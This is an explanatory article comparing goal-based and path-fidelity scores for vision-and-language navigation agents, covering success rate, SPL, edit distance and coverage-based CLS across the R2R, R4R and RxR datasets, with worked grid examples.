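# Path fidelity versus goal success in scoring instruction following

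## What is being scored when an agent follows directions?

In vision-and-language navigation (VLN), an agent follows written or spoken directions through a building or street using camera images. The agent is a program that sometimes drives a robot but more often moves a viewpoint through a simulation of a real house. Researchers who build these agents need to score how well each one followed its directions, and there is more than one reasonable way to do so.

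Two agents receive the instruction "Go through the kitchen, past the stairs, and stop in the bedroom." The first does exactly that. The second takes a door from the hallway straight into the bedroom and stops by the bed. Both end up in the right room, and the second gets there sooner, but it never enters the kitchen. Whether it followed the instruction as well as the first depends on whether the score measures only where an agent stops or also the route it takes.

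### The task and the reference path

Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, gave the task the form that later work built on. The agent starts in a building it has never seen, with one text to follow and no map. At each step it gets a camera image from its current position and chooses a move, until it chooses a stop action, which ends the episode. Their dataset, Room-to-Room (R2R), holds 21,567 instructions averaging 29 words, for scans of 90 buildings, including houses, offices, hotels and churches. One instruction sends the agent upstairs past a piano and has it wait by some moose antlers on a wall.

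Every instruction describes a recorded route, called the reference path. To build R2R, the researchers first picked a start and a goal, usually in different rooms, and computed a route between them. They then showed the route as coloured markers in a 3D view to paid workers, who wrote directions "so that a smart robot can find the goal location". They collected three instructions for each path. The researchers also told the workers that a follower did not have to keep exactly to the marked path, as long as it reached the goal.

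The reference path records what the writer was looking at, but it is weaker evidence of what the writer would have insisted on. One R2R path climbs a staircase to a bedroom. Two of its three instructions mention passing a bathroom, while the third mentions only a doorway. An agent that took a route avoiding the bathroom would disobey two of the instructions but not the third, even though all three share the same reference path.

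### Jumping between viewpoints, or walking

The R2R scans consist of panoramic photographs taken about 2.25 m apart, with about 117 per building. Anderson and colleagues linked pairs of viewpoints wherever a robot could get from one to the other, removed links longer than 5 m, and checked the result by hand. The agent moves by choosing a linked viewpoint and jumping directly to it, which *MemVLN* (2026) calls "teleporting". An R2R route takes four to six of these jumps.

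Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020) objected in *Beyond the Nav-Graph* that the graph reduces the task to what is in essence "visually-guided graph search". Even in an unfamiliar building, the links show the agent where it can go. Each jump lands exactly on target, past any furniture in between. The agent also always knows its position and heading, which are hard for real robots to determine indoors.

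Krantz and colleagues instead used a continuous environment, where the agent can stand at any open point on the floor. It can move forward 0.25 m, turn 15 degrees left or right, or stop. They transferred the R2R routes and instructions to this environment, and later papers call the result R2R-CE. About 23% of the routes could not be transferred, some because the 3D reconstruction had a hole in it and others because someone had moved a chair between photographs. The average route in R2R-CE takes about 56 actions, and an agent can get stuck against a table, which cannot happen on R2R's original navigation graph. Their best agent reached the goal in roughly a third of episodes in unfamiliar buildings.

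Training in this setting takes a lot of computation because episodes run about ten times longer than on the graph, according to *Bridging the Gap Between Learning in Discrete and Continuous Environments* (2022). In many agents, therefore, one part of the program picks a nearby waypoint and a separate controller takes the small steps to reach it.

On a graph or in a continuous environment, the agent produces a list of positions that we can compare with another list. The list has half a dozen widely spaced points on a graph but dozens of closely spaced ones in a continuous environment, where turning on the spot also adds actions without adding distance. A measure that compares paths point by point has to handle both kinds of list.

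### Where the agent stops

The oldest VLN scores look only at the end of the walk. Navigation error is the distance between the place where the agent stops and the goal, meaning the end of the reference path. If $p_T$ is the agent's last position and $g$ is the goal, then

$$NE = d(p_T, g),$$

where $d$ is the length of the shortest walkable route between two points. An episode is a success if this error is smaller than the success radius, $d_{th}$, which indoor VLN usually sets at 3 m. The success rate (SR) is the share of episodes that succeed:

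$$SR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[NE_i < d_{th}\right].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the number of episodes. Anderson and colleagues chose 3 m because it allows an error of about one viewpoint. It is also well under 5 m, the length of the shortest route they kept, so an agent that never moves cannot succeed.

The distance between an agent's stopping point and its goal should be measured along the shortest walkable path, because a straight line can pass through walls. If an agent stops in a corridor one metre from a bed on the other side of a wall, and the way round through the door is nine metres, a straight-line measure would count that as a near-perfect stop. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), the report of a working group on common standards for navigation research, recommended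 the shortest-path distance for this reason. Published definitions still disagree. *A Survey on Improving Human Robot Collaboration through Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Yakolli, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) defines navigation error as a shortest-path distance, while *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a straight-line formula and bases the success rate on it, though the formula may be only shorthand. Comparing success rates from two papers therefore requires checking which distance the code used, because in a building with thin walls or several floors, a straight-line measure can only make agents look better.

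The size of the radius also matters. The 2018 working group suggested a default of twice the agent's body width. That came to 0.4 m in its Matterport3D test scenarios, which use the same buildings as R2R. VLN kept its 3 m radius, which is generous indoors. An agent can stop in the hallway outside a bedroom and still be within 3 m of a goal near the door.

Both of these early papers insist that the agent itself must declare that it has finished. Otherwise an agent could wander through the goal by accident and get credit for it. To see how much of an agent's trouble lies in recognising the goal, researchers also report the oracle success rate (OSR), which scores each walk as if the agent had stopped at its closest point to the goal:

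$$OSR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\min_t\, d(p_{i,t}, g_i) < d_{th}\right].$$

Here $p_{i,t}$ is the agent's position at step $t$ of episode $i$. Oracle success is never lower than ordinary success on the same walks. It is only a diagnostic, since an agent that toured the entire building would score 100%.

The R2R test set gives a feel for the numbers:

| Follower | Navigation error | Success rate | Oracle success rate |
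| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1.61 m | 86.4% | 90.2% |
| Trained agent of 2017 | 7.85 m | 20.4% | 26.6% |
| Random agent | 9.77 m | 13.2% | 18.3% |

Human participants clicked through the same viewpoints with the same instructions and earned a bonus for stopping within 3 m of the goal. In almost 4% of episodes, they came within that distance and then stopped farther away. The random agent turned to an arbitrary heading and made five forward moves, about the length of an R2R route. Agents have improved greatly since then, and Wang and colleagues put the best success rates in unfamiliar simulated buildings above 85%.

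None of these scores uses the shape of the agent's path. In the R2R paper, Anderson and colleagues deliberately left the full path out of the evaluation, arguing that many instructions do not specify one. A later refinement, success weighted by path length (SPL), accounts for how far the agent travelled but not which route it took.

### Three agents on a grid

Readers can compare the measures by hand in a small example. Nine points sit on a floor in three rows of three, with neighbouring points 2 m apart. There are no walls, so walking distance equals straight-line distance. The labels give each point's position in metres, and the lines mark the described route.

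```
(0,4) ---- (2,4) ---- (4,4)
  |                     |
(0,2)      (2,2)      (4,2)
  |                     |
(0,0)      (2,0)      (4,0)
START                 GOAL
```

The instruction describes the reference path, which goes up the left side, across the top and down the right side. The path has 7 points and is 12 m long, but it ends only 4 m from its start. The success radius is 3 m. R2R has no detours like this because its reference paths are shortest routes.

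Agent A ignores the described route and walks along the bottom row to the goal. Agent B follows the route all the way round. Agent C follows the route but stops at the top right corner, after the first 5 points.

| Agent | Points visited, in order | Distance walked | Navigation error | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (0,0), (2,0), (4,0) | 4 m | 0 m | yes |
| B | (0,0), (0,2), (0,4), (2,4), (4,4), (4,2), (4,0) | 12 m | 0 m | yes |
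| C | (0,0), (0,2), (0,4), (2,4), (4,4) | 8 m | 4 m | no |

A and B score the same on both measures. C stops a metre too far from the goal to count as a success, and its navigation error of 4 m is the same as that of an agent that never leaves the start.

### Scores from before VLN

Researchers graded followers of route instructions years before R2R, and not always by the destination. In *Learning to Follow Navigational Directions*, Vogel and Jurafsky (2010) used the HCRC Map Task, a collection of 128 recorded conversations. In each, two people have maps with named landmarks. One map also shows a route, which its owner describes to the other person, who cannot see it. Vogel and Jurafsky trained a program to act as the follower and scored it on the order in which it visited the landmarks and whether it passed them on the correct side.

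Order was scored by splitting each path into transitions from one landmark to the next. Precision is the share of the program's transitions that also occur in the true route, and recall is the share of the true route's transitions that the program made. If a route runs from a mill to a well, then a farm, then a bridge, it has three transitions. A program that goes from the mill to the well to the bridge makes two transitions and gets one right, so its precision is 1/2 and its recall is 1/3. A program that goes straight from the mill to the bridge scores zero on both, even though it finishes in the right place.

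Their program scored 48.2 out of 100 for order and 61.2 for side, on a measure that combines precision and recall. A baseline that ignored the direction words and always moved to the nearest landmark scored 32.2 for order and 52.2 for side. Evidently a program could get a fair side score without understanding much, and the order score distinguished the two programs better.

In *Learning to Interpret Natural Language Navigation Instructions from Observations*, Chen and Mooney (2011) framed the task around reaching a destination. A system should turn directions into a plan and carry it out to get to the place the speaker had in mind. They also checked the plans by comparing them step by step with plans written by hand. Their 706 instructions came from an earlier project, in which six people explored virtual hallways and then wrote directions between numbered positions. Instructions for the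 same route vary widely. One writer counts the hallway segments and mentions a hatrack at the turn. Another only describes the destination, a dead end with a yellow floor and fish on the walls, so any route that ends there follows the instruction equally well.

Later surveys sort the tasks by what their instructions contain, but they do not fully agree. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Vision-Language Navigation*, separate goal-oriented instructions from route-oriented ones, which describe the way in detail. They class R2R as route-oriented, even though its own paper scored only the endpoint. They class LANI, a set of directions between landmarks on a simulated grass field, as goal-oriented. Gu, Stefani and colleagues (2022), in *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, instead group LANI with R2R among tasks with step-by-step route descriptions.

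Formal definitions of VLN differ in the same way. Wang and colleagues define the agent's objective as maximising its chance of stopping within the success radius, with no term for the route. In *Core Challenges in Embodied Vision-Language Planning* (2021), Francis, Kitamura and colleagues say the agent should produce the actions that best fit the instruction "and thus" the true solution, so the reference path serves as a proxy for the instruction. Gu and colleagues divide the metrics similarly, into goal-oriented metrics and path-fidelity metrics, which measure how closely the agent's whole path matches the reference path.

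For any walk, including those of A, B and C, one can therefore ask separately whether the agent reached the goal and whether it followed the directions.

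## Why did reaching the goal become the standard measure, and what does it miss?

An endpoint is easy to grade because an agent either stops within 3 m of the goal or does not. Captions are harder to grade, since two good ones for the same photograph may share almost no words. In the R2R paper, Anderson and colleagues counted this among the strengths of their task, noting that compared with captioning or dialogue about images, "success is clearly measurable".

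The 2018 working group on navigation research then turned the habit into a standard. Papers from the previous two years had often used incompatible task definitions and test procedures, and the group hoped that agreement would speed up progress, as it had in computer vision. In the group's report, Anderson and colleagues recommended using the stop action and walkable distances, and adopting success weighted by path length (SPL) as the primary measure.

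The group considered three kinds of goal: a point given by coordinates, an object such as a refrigerator, and an area such as a kitchen. It treated directions in ordinary language as another way to specify a point, and gave R2R as its example. If the directions only identify a place, the agent may take any route, and a scorer only has to check whether it reached the place and whether it walked further than necessary.

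### How SPL works

For episode $i$, let $S_i$ be 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it did not. Let $\ell_i$ be the shortest walkable distance from start to goal, and let $L_i$ be the distance the agent actually travelled. Over $N$ episodes,

$$SPL = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(L_i,\ \ell_i)}.$$

A failed episode scores 0, and a successful one scores the shortest distance to the goal divided by the distance travelled, so an agent that walks twice as far as necessary scores 0.5. The maximum in the denominator keeps the score from exceeding 1 when an agent stops a little short of the goal. For example, on a 10 m route with a 3 m success radius, an agent can walk 8 m, stop and succeed. Without the maximum, it would score 10/8, or 1.25.

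The working group gave three examples. An agent that succeeds in half its episodes, always by the shortest path, has an SPL of 0.5. So does an agent that always succeeds but walks twice the necessary distance. An agent with both faults scores 0.25. The first two agents have very different faults, and the group encouraged researchers to publish other figures with SPL, such as the final distance to the goal and the number of collisions. It called SPL "rather stringent" and expected 0.5 to be a good result in an unfamiliar, reasonably complex building. It also suggested measuring people's SPL on each dataset to calibrate the scale.

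SPL does what the group wanted for a robot sent to find an object. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) tested a general-purpose OpenAI model on 50 searches for objects in scanned homes. The model found the object in 82% of the searches, but only after substantial detours that a success rate does not measure.

Even for point goals, the shortest path is not always the fastest, as *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (Yokoyama, Ha and Batra, 2021) points out. A robot that can steer while it drives may save time by taking a corner wide, but the extra distance lowers its SPL. Stopping to turn on the spot, or pausing, does not lower SPL at all. The paper proposes the same formula with times in place of distances. In tests on a real robot in an apartment, the agent that could steer while moving was 35% faster than one that had to stop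 for every turn, though both had the same top speeds.

### What SPL corrected

SPL most clearly exposed the practice of searching many routes before answering. In *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Fried, Hu and colleagues (2018) trained one program, the follower, to turn an instruction into a route, and another, the speaker, to turn a route into an instruction. At test time, the follower explored the navigation graph and produced up to 40 candidate routes, each with a different end. The speaker then estimated how likely it would have been to produce the agent's instruction from each candidate. The agent chose the route with the best combined score from the two programs, with the speaker's estimate weighted more heavily. The full system reached the goal in 53.5% of test episodes.

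A robot could do this only by walking the candidate routes, because it has to stand in a room to see what is there. The rules of the R2R test server also forbade making several attempts and submitting the best one. *Self-Monitoring Navigation Agent via Auxiliary Progress Estimation* (2019) also used such a search, and it explains how its submission complied. The researchers logged the whole search as a single walk, in which the agent went to the end of each candidate route, backtracked to where the next one branched off, and walked the chosen route last. Success rate and navigation error were the same as if it had walked only the chosen route, since both depend only on the final viewpoint.

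Test results collected in *The Regretful Agent* (2019) show what the search cost:

| Agent | Distance travelled | Success rate | SPL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speaker-Follower, one route | 14.8 m | 35% | 0.28 |
| Speaker-Follower, searching | 1,257 m | 53% | 0.01 |
| Self-Monitoring, one route | 17.1 m | 43% | 0.32 |
| Self-Monitoring, searching | 373 m | 61% | 0.02 |

An R2R route is about 10 m long, but the Speaker-Follower agent raised its success rate by 18 points by walking more than a kilometre. Self-Monitoring used a shorter walk, partly because it placed similar candidate routes next to each other, which reduced backtracking.

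Researchers responded by keeping separate categories. *Learning to Navigate Unseen Environments* (2019) reported results in separate columns for agents that walk once, agents that search many routes (beam search), and agents that may explore the building beforehand. Prior exploration is reasonable to allow, since a robot vacuum cleaner works in the same home every day, but the 2018 group had asked researchers to state how much of it an agent got. *Vision-Language Navigation with Self-Supervised Auxiliary Reasoning Tasks* (2019) ranked the agents that walk once and those that explore beforehand by SPL, but ranked the beam-search agents by success rate, so an SPL near zero did not affect their ranking.

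*Scaling Data Generation in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2023) reproduces the public R2R leaderboard from July 2023, when the ranking still depended on the choice of measure. Four of the six best programs by success rate used beam search and had an SPL of 1%. None of those four appeared among the leaders by SPL. The best program on both lists had a success rate of 80% and an SPL of 70%, compared with 86% and 76% for people.

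### Doing as told costs points

SPL compares the agent's walk with the shortest path to the goal, and the reference path does not appear in the formula at all. On the nine-point grid, where the instruction describes the long way round, the shortest distance from start to goal is 4 m:

| Agent | What it did | Distance walked | SPL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Went straight along the bottom row | 4 m | 4/4 = 1.0 |
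| B | Followed the whole described route | 12 m | 4/12 = 0.33 |
| C | Followed the route but stopped 4 m from the goal | 8 m | 0 |

Agent A ignored the instruction and scored 1, while Agent B followed it perfectly and scored a third. Success rate at least gave them the same score. An agent that partly disobeyed, by going up to the middle row, crossing there and coming down to the goal, would walk 8 m and score 0.5, which is also more than B.

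Replacing the shortest distance in the formula with the length of the described route, 12 m, removes the penalty for following the route but adds none for ignoring it. Agent B now correctly scores 12/12. Agent A also scores 1, because the denominator is the larger of its 4 m path and the 12 m route, and a formula that uses only lengths has no information about where an agent went.

The same thing happens in a real floor plan. *Stay on the Path* (Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues, 2019) opens with a winding route and two agents. One heads straight for the goal and receives an SPL of 1.0. The other stays close to the described route throughout and receives 0.17, which means it walked about six times the direct distance. The paper proposes a measure of path coverage (CLS) that ranks the two agents in the opposite order.

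### Why nobody noticed on R2R

Users of SPL did not immediately notice how badly it ranks agents because every R2R reference path is the shortest path between its two ends on the navigation graph. An agent that follows the instruction exactly therefore gets an SPL of 1, and one that wanders off loses points for the extra distance, much as it would under a measure of path fidelity. This is why Jain and colleagues found that SPL and their coverage measure gave consistent results on R2R.

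*Rethinking the Spatial Route Prior in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Zhou, Liu and Mu, 2021) calculates how much easier the task becomes when an agent has the map and can assume that the route is a shortest path. Two viewpoints on the graph hardly ever have more than one shortest path between them, so the start and destination almost always determine the route. The agent then only has to choose the destination from about 117 viewpoints. With about four links per viewpoint, an agent deciding step by step has to choose among roughly 280 possible routes of four steps, or 4,750 of six.

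Their agent had no map in advance, so it first explored about 40 viewpoints and then picked a destination among them. In unfamiliar validation buildings it succeeded 73% of the time, and 78% with a speaker program like the one Fried and colleagues used. Earlier agents that searched before answering had plateaued at about 73%. Whenever such an agent picks the right endpoint, it also gets the right path, whether or not it used the words about the middle of the route.

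Zhou and colleagues argue that this is more than a quirk of the dataset, because people who give directions usually do choose the shortest route, or a chain of shortest routes between places they want the other person to pass. That seems right for many everyday directions. It also means that a test made of typical directions will contain few cases where following the directions differs from taking the shortest route to the goal.

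Many R2R routes are so straight that even a very crude agent can reach the goal. In *Room-Across-Room*, Ku, Anderson and colleagues (2020) gave a program the correct first step and had it continue straight for a fixed number of steps. It read no instructions and looked at no images, yet it succeeded in 27.2% of R2R episodes in the unfamiliar validation buildings. The trained agent in the original R2R paper succeeded in 21.8% of episodes in the same buildings, though it was not given the first step.

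### R4R: two routes joined end to end

Jain and colleagues created indirect routes by joining pairs of R2R routes into a new dataset, Room-for-Room (R4R). They joined route A to route B whenever the end of A was within the 3 m success radius of the start of B, and filled any gap with the shortest path between the two points. They also joined the routes' instructions. Each route has three instructions, so every pair yields nine combined texts, and the training set grew from about 14,000 examples to about 234,000 without any new instructions being written.

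In the validation buildings that agents have not seen in training, R4R routes average 20.2 m, while the direct distance from start to end averages 10.1 m. In R2R both averages are 9.5 m. An agent that follows a reference path exactly has an SPL equal to the direct distance divided by the route length. An agent that follows every R4R route exactly would therefore have a mean SPL of about 0.5. This is an approximation because an average of ratios need not equal the ratio of two averages.

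The joined routes can be odd. In one example from the paper, the first half of the text sends the agent down a narrow hall to an exit and ends "Go out the door and wait." The second half begins "Turn around and enter the bedroom." The agent has to understand that it should no longer wait, and that going to the door was only a stage on the way to a bedroom. Where a gap separated the two routes, the text leaves up to 3 m of the reference path undescribed.

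The joining rule also sets no minimum distance between the start of the first route and the end of the second, so R4R lacks the 5 m minimum that kept agents from succeeding on R2R by standing still. This may partly explain why a random agent succeeds in 13.8% of R4R validation episodes against 5.2% on R2R, although it also walks more than twice as far on R4R and has more chances to reach the goal by chance. SPL is also least usable on out-and-back routes. If a route returned exactly to its start, the shortest distance would be zero, and an agent that walked the whole loop as instructed would score zero.

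### RxR: indirect routes that people described

Ku and colleagues set four conditions for the paths in their dataset, Room-Across-Room (RxR). Path lengths should vary widely, so that an agent gains little by learning the usual length. Some paths should approach the goal indirectly. Paths should not go in circles or keep changing direction, because people find such routes hard to describe and follow. Together, the paths should cover each building evenly.

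The researchers chose each route in two stages. A program first listed sequences of connecting rooms, with at most five rooms, no room repeated and no more than two floors. It then picked a random viewpoint in the first room and another in the last, and computed the shortest path between them that goes through the rooms in the listed order. For example, if the sequence is hallway, kitchen, stairs, bedroom, the path can't use a door from the hallway straight into the bedroom, because the kitchen comes next on the list. The path may therefore take a detour through other rooms, but it makes no aimless turns inside any of them. The researchers found such paths easy to describe even at 20 steps.

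From all these candidates, the program repeatedly added the path with the lowest value of

$$\frac{d(p_1, p_m)}{L(p_{1:m})} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} O(p_i).$$

Here $p_1, \ldots, p_m$ are the viewpoints on the path, $d$ is the shortest distance between its two ends, $L$ is its length, and $O(p_i)$ is the number of paths already chosen that pass through viewpoint $p_i$. The first term is 1 for a direct path and smaller for a roundabout one. It equals the SPL of an agent that follows the path perfectly, so the selection favours paths on which such an agent would get a low SPL. The second term favours parts of the building that few chosen paths cover.

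People then described the routes aloud while moving along them in the simulator, and typed up their own recordings. They spoke English, Hindi or Telugu, and none of the roughly 126,000 instructions is a translation of another. Unlike the R2R researchers, Ku and colleagues told the speakers that their instructions should also help followers stay on the path. The instructions average 78 words, compared with 29 in R2R, and mention more objects along the way.

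Other people checked each instruction by listening to it and trying to walk the route. If two followers in a row failed, the route went back for a new description. Followers passed if they stopped within 3 m of the end, so even this check measured goal success, and they passed 93.9% of the time. The Galbot Team tested the GPT-6 Astra model on a sample of 50 RxR episodes, and its 92% success rate is close to that level.

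RxR paths average 14.9 m, and 44.5% of them are not the shortest way to the goal. Across the whole dataset, paths are on average 27.4% longer than the shortest route. Because the direct paths add no extra length, the indirect ones must be roughly 60% longer on average. The program that takes one correct step and then goes straight succeeds in 13.7% of RxR validation episodes, half its rate on R2R, and its SPL is 7.5%, down from 25.7% on R2R.

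R4R and RxR routes are still far from random. Zhou and colleagues divided routes into the longest possible stretches that are each a shortest path, and an R4R route of about 12 steps had 3.3 such stretches on average. Per step, RxR routes had slightly more stretches, and random walks through the same buildings had three to four times as many. An agent can therefore still take shortest paths between a few intermediate points, but it needs to know those points, and the instruction is the natural source.

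Researchers therefore use different measures for different datasets. In *PRET*, for example, Lu, Meng and Zheng (2024) treat SPL as the primary measure on R2R and use it to select the best version of their agent. On RxR, they call SPL unsuitable and use measures of path similarity instead.

### How often the two routes differ

In R2R-CE, the version of R2R in which agents take small steps across the open floor, the reference paths run through the old camera positions, but agents no longer have to pass through them. The shortest walk to the goal can therefore differ from the reference path. *Language-Aligned Waypoint (LAW) Supervision for Vision-and-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (Raychaudhuri et al., 2021) compared the two for every training and validation episode using normalized dynamic time warping (nDTW), a score from 0 to 1 for how well two paths match when their points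 are aligned in order. The shortest path scored below 0.8 against the reference path in only about 6% of episodes. The cutoff is a choice, and a stricter one would give a larger share, but in most episodes an agent clearly has no real alternative to the described route.

A measure can distinguish following the instructions from merely reaching the goal only on routes where the reference path differs from the shortest path. Suppose an agent works out the destination from the last sentence of each instruction and always takes the shortest way there. On R2R-CE, it would clearly leave the reference path in about 6% of episodes, so its average score on a path measure would barely drop. On RxR, a path measure could detect the shortcut in up to 44.5% of episodes. In the remaining 55.5%, the agent would get a perfect score even on the best path measure available.

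Averages over a whole dataset therefore hide most of the relevant evidence. Raychaudhuri and colleagues grouped their validation episodes by how similar the shortest path was to the reference path and scored each group separately. Their agent trained to return to the described path most clearly outperformed one trained to head for the goal in the groups where the two paths differed most. They could not repeat the comparison on the test set because the R2R-CE leaderboard reported no path measure. Both agents had a success rate of 28% and an SPL of 25% on that set.

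## How do coverage measures compare two paths?

On the nine-point grid, SPL gave agent A a perfect score even though the agent ignored its instruction. A measure of path fidelity has to compare both paths in full, and there are several ways to do that. Jain and colleagues listed what such a measure should do, then proposed one.

### Five properties of a path measure

| Property | What it requires | Success rate | SPL |
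| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path similarity | The score depends on every point of both paths | no | no |
| Soft penalties | Large deviations cost more than small ones | no | yes |
| Unique optimum | Only an exact copy of the reference path scores 1 | no | no |
| Scale invariance | Scores from different datasets are comparable | yes | yes |
| Tractability | A program can compute the score quickly | yes | yes |

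Success rate depends only on the last point of each path, so an agent that stops 3.1 m from the goal scores zero, just like one that never left the start. Jain and colleagues credit SPL with soft penalties because each unnecessary metre lowers the score a little. This is generous, since the "unnecessary" metres may lie on the described route, as agent B's did.

The survey *Deep Learning for Embodied Vision Navigation* (2021) adopts the same properties but says that SPL has a unique optimum. Jain and colleagues disagree, because a building can contain several equally short routes to the goal. The grid supports their view, since SPL ranks A above B even though B copied the reference path. Even where the reference path is the only shortest route, an agent can stop 2 m early, count as successful and still have an SPL of 1.

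Navigation error is unsuitable as a general measure because it is not scale invariant. An error of 10 m is small on a city street but very large in an apartment. Tractability is easy to achieve, because a program can compute the shortest distances between all the viewpoints in a building once and store them. Comparing two paths then takes at most one lookup per pair of points, or at most 21 lookups for agent A and its reference path.

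The unique optimum is the most debatable of the five. Jain and colleagues want the perfect score to be unambiguous, so they treat the reference path as a "golden standard". Every other route is then worse by definition, however well it fits the instructions. Ku and colleagues give an example from RxR in which a person follows spoken directions to a gym room by a slightly longer path than the speaker's. The follower sees much the same things at the same points in the text and reaches the right corner, but a measure with a unique optimum must give that path less than a perfect score.

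Some researchers deliberately choose measures that accept more than one path. *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2025) scores a planned drive by whether it ends in a lane that belongs to the route. If several parallel lanes belong to the route, ending in any of them earns full marks, because the car should understand the driver's intention and need not keep to one lane. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2025) counts it as a merit when a measure ignores the order of points, since the real world often offers several valid paths, whereas the 2021 survey counts sensitivity to order as a merit.

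Researchers can also limit the harm of scoring against a single reference path. *Memory-Maze* (2024), a test of navigation for guiding blind people, used directions that participants gave for set routes. When a participant described a different route, the researchers made that one the reference path. *EmbodiedWorld-200K* (2026) keeps a path measure that penalizes valid alternatives, but in every main comparison it also reports an endpoint error, which does not penalize them. Using a single correct path makes a formula simpler, but a score slightly below 1 is weak evidence that an agent disobeyed, because a harmless detour can also produce it.

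### Counting edits between two routes

The first VLN measure to use the whole reference path came from street navigation. In *Touchdown*, Chen, Suhr and colleagues (2018) built an environment from 29,641 Google Street View panoramas of New York City, each linked to its neighbours along the streets. The agent follows written directions to a place where the writer has hidden a teddy bear. An episode counts as a success if the agent stops at the goal panorama or one directly linked to it.

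Their measure is success weighted by edit distance (SED). The edit distance between two sequences, also called the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. If the reference path visits panoramas a, b, c, d, e and the agent visits a, b, x, d, e, one substitution is enough, so the edit distance is 1. For a reference path $R_i$ and an agent's path $P_i$,

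$$SED = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{lev}(R_i, P_i)}{\max(|R_i|,\ |P_i|)}\right).$$

$S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the vertical bars give the number of panoramas in a path. The agent in the example scores 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. For SED, Chen and colleagues compare only the sequence of panoramas and ignore changes of heading, although the 2021 survey describes the measure as taking turns into account.

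Jain and colleagues use a slightly different version, which compares moves instead of panoramas. A move is a pair of successive points, so a path with 7 points has 6 moves, and the formula divides by the number of moves in the longer path. Agent A shares only its start and goal with the reference path, so it needs 5 edits to 7 points and scores 2/7, or 0.29, on the original version. It scores 0 on the version with moves because it shares no moves with the reference path. Agent B scores 1 on both. Agent C also scores 0 because it failed, although its four moves match the first four of the six in the reference path.

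Chen and colleagues designed SED for environments "where a specific correct path exists". This fits Manhattan, where panoramas lie in a line along each street and leaving the line usually means taking another street. Indoors, viewpoints may lie side by side. Suppose a wide hall has two rows of them, and the reference path runs down the left row. An agent crosses to the right row with its first move, walks the length of the hall, and crosses back with its last move to stop on the goal. None of its moves joins the same two points as a move on the reference path, so every move needs an edit and SED is 0. An agent that left the hall and reached the goal through the kitchen would also get 0.

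SED therefore lacks soft penalties, though Jain and colleagues say it has the other four properties. In their example, SED is 0 both for a path close to the reference path and for one far from it, while their own measure gives 0.89 for the close path and 0.48 for the far one. The problem is worse in a continuous environment, where an agent may stay a few centimetres off the described route throughout and never stand exactly on it.

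At least one published set of SED scores is also doubtful. In *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019) report an SED of 16.5% for random walks on R4R, against 9.6% and 9.4% for two trained agents, and they count this against the measure. The 16.5% cannot have come from the formula they print, because the same table gives the random walks a success rate of 13.7%. SED can never exceed the success rate, since each successful episode adds at most 1 and each failure adds nothing.

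SED has largely dropped out of use since then. *Mem4Nav* (2025) reports results on the Touchdown routes themselves without it, and the 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues does not list it among VLN measures.

### From coverage to CLS

Jain and colleagues replaced exact matches with distances in their measure, coverage weighted by length score (CLS). Its calculation starts from the reference path. For each point $r$ on that path, a program finds the agent's nearest approach at any time during the walk:

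$$d(r, P) = \min_{p \in P} d(r, p).$$

It then turns the distance into credit for that point. The credit is 1 if the agent stood on the point and shrinks exponentially as the distance grows, at a rate set by the success radius $d_{th}$. With the usual radius of 3 m, the values are:

| Nearest approach | 0 m | 1 m | 2 m | 3 m | 4 m | 6 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit | 1 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

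Path coverage (PC) is the average credit over the $n$ points $r_1, \ldots, r_n$ of the reference path:

$$PC(P, R) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{-d(r_k,\,P)/d_{th}}.$$

The exponential makes the penalties soft, so the score for a point falls gradually as the agent passes farther from it, whereas success cuts off at 3 m. Dividing by the success radius makes scores comparable between places of different sizes, provided that researchers choose a radius that suits each place. The choice has a large effect. An agent that passes 2 m from a point scores 0.51 for it with a 3 m radius, but less than 0.01 with the 0.4 m radius that the 2018 working group suggested for navigation tests in the same buildings.

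Coverage alone would be easy to exploit. Extra walking never lowers it, because walking further can't increase the agent's closest distance to any point on the reference path. An agent that toured the whole building would score 1 on both coverage and oracle success for every instruction, so the measure also needs a term for path length.

Comparing the agent's distance directly with the length of the reference path would penalize an agent that stops early twice, once for the points it missed and again for the metres it did not walk. Jain and colleagues instead ask how long a path should be, given how much of the route it covered. If an agent covered half the route, they expect it to have walked half the distance. With $PL$ for the length of a path, the expected length is

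$$EPL(P, R) = PC(P, R)\cdot PL(R).$$

The length score (LS) compares the agent's actual distance with this expected length:

$$LS(P, R) = \frac{EPL(P, R)}{EPL(P, R) + |EPL(P, R) - PL(P)|}.$$

The length score is 1 when the path's length equals the expected length. For a path that is too long, the formula simplifies to the expected length divided by the distance walked, so an agent that walks twice as far as expected gets 0.5. Paths that are too short lose less, because even an agent that never moves has a length score of 0.5. Only poor coverage lowers that agent's total further.

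CLS is the product of the two terms:

$$CLS(P, R) = PC(P, R)\cdot LS(P, R).$$

CLS resembles SPL in structure, but it replaces success with coverage and the shortest distance to the goal with the expected length. Because CLS is a product, an agent scores poorly if it covers little of the path, even if it walks the right distance, or if it wanders aimlessly, even if it passes every point.

### The three agents

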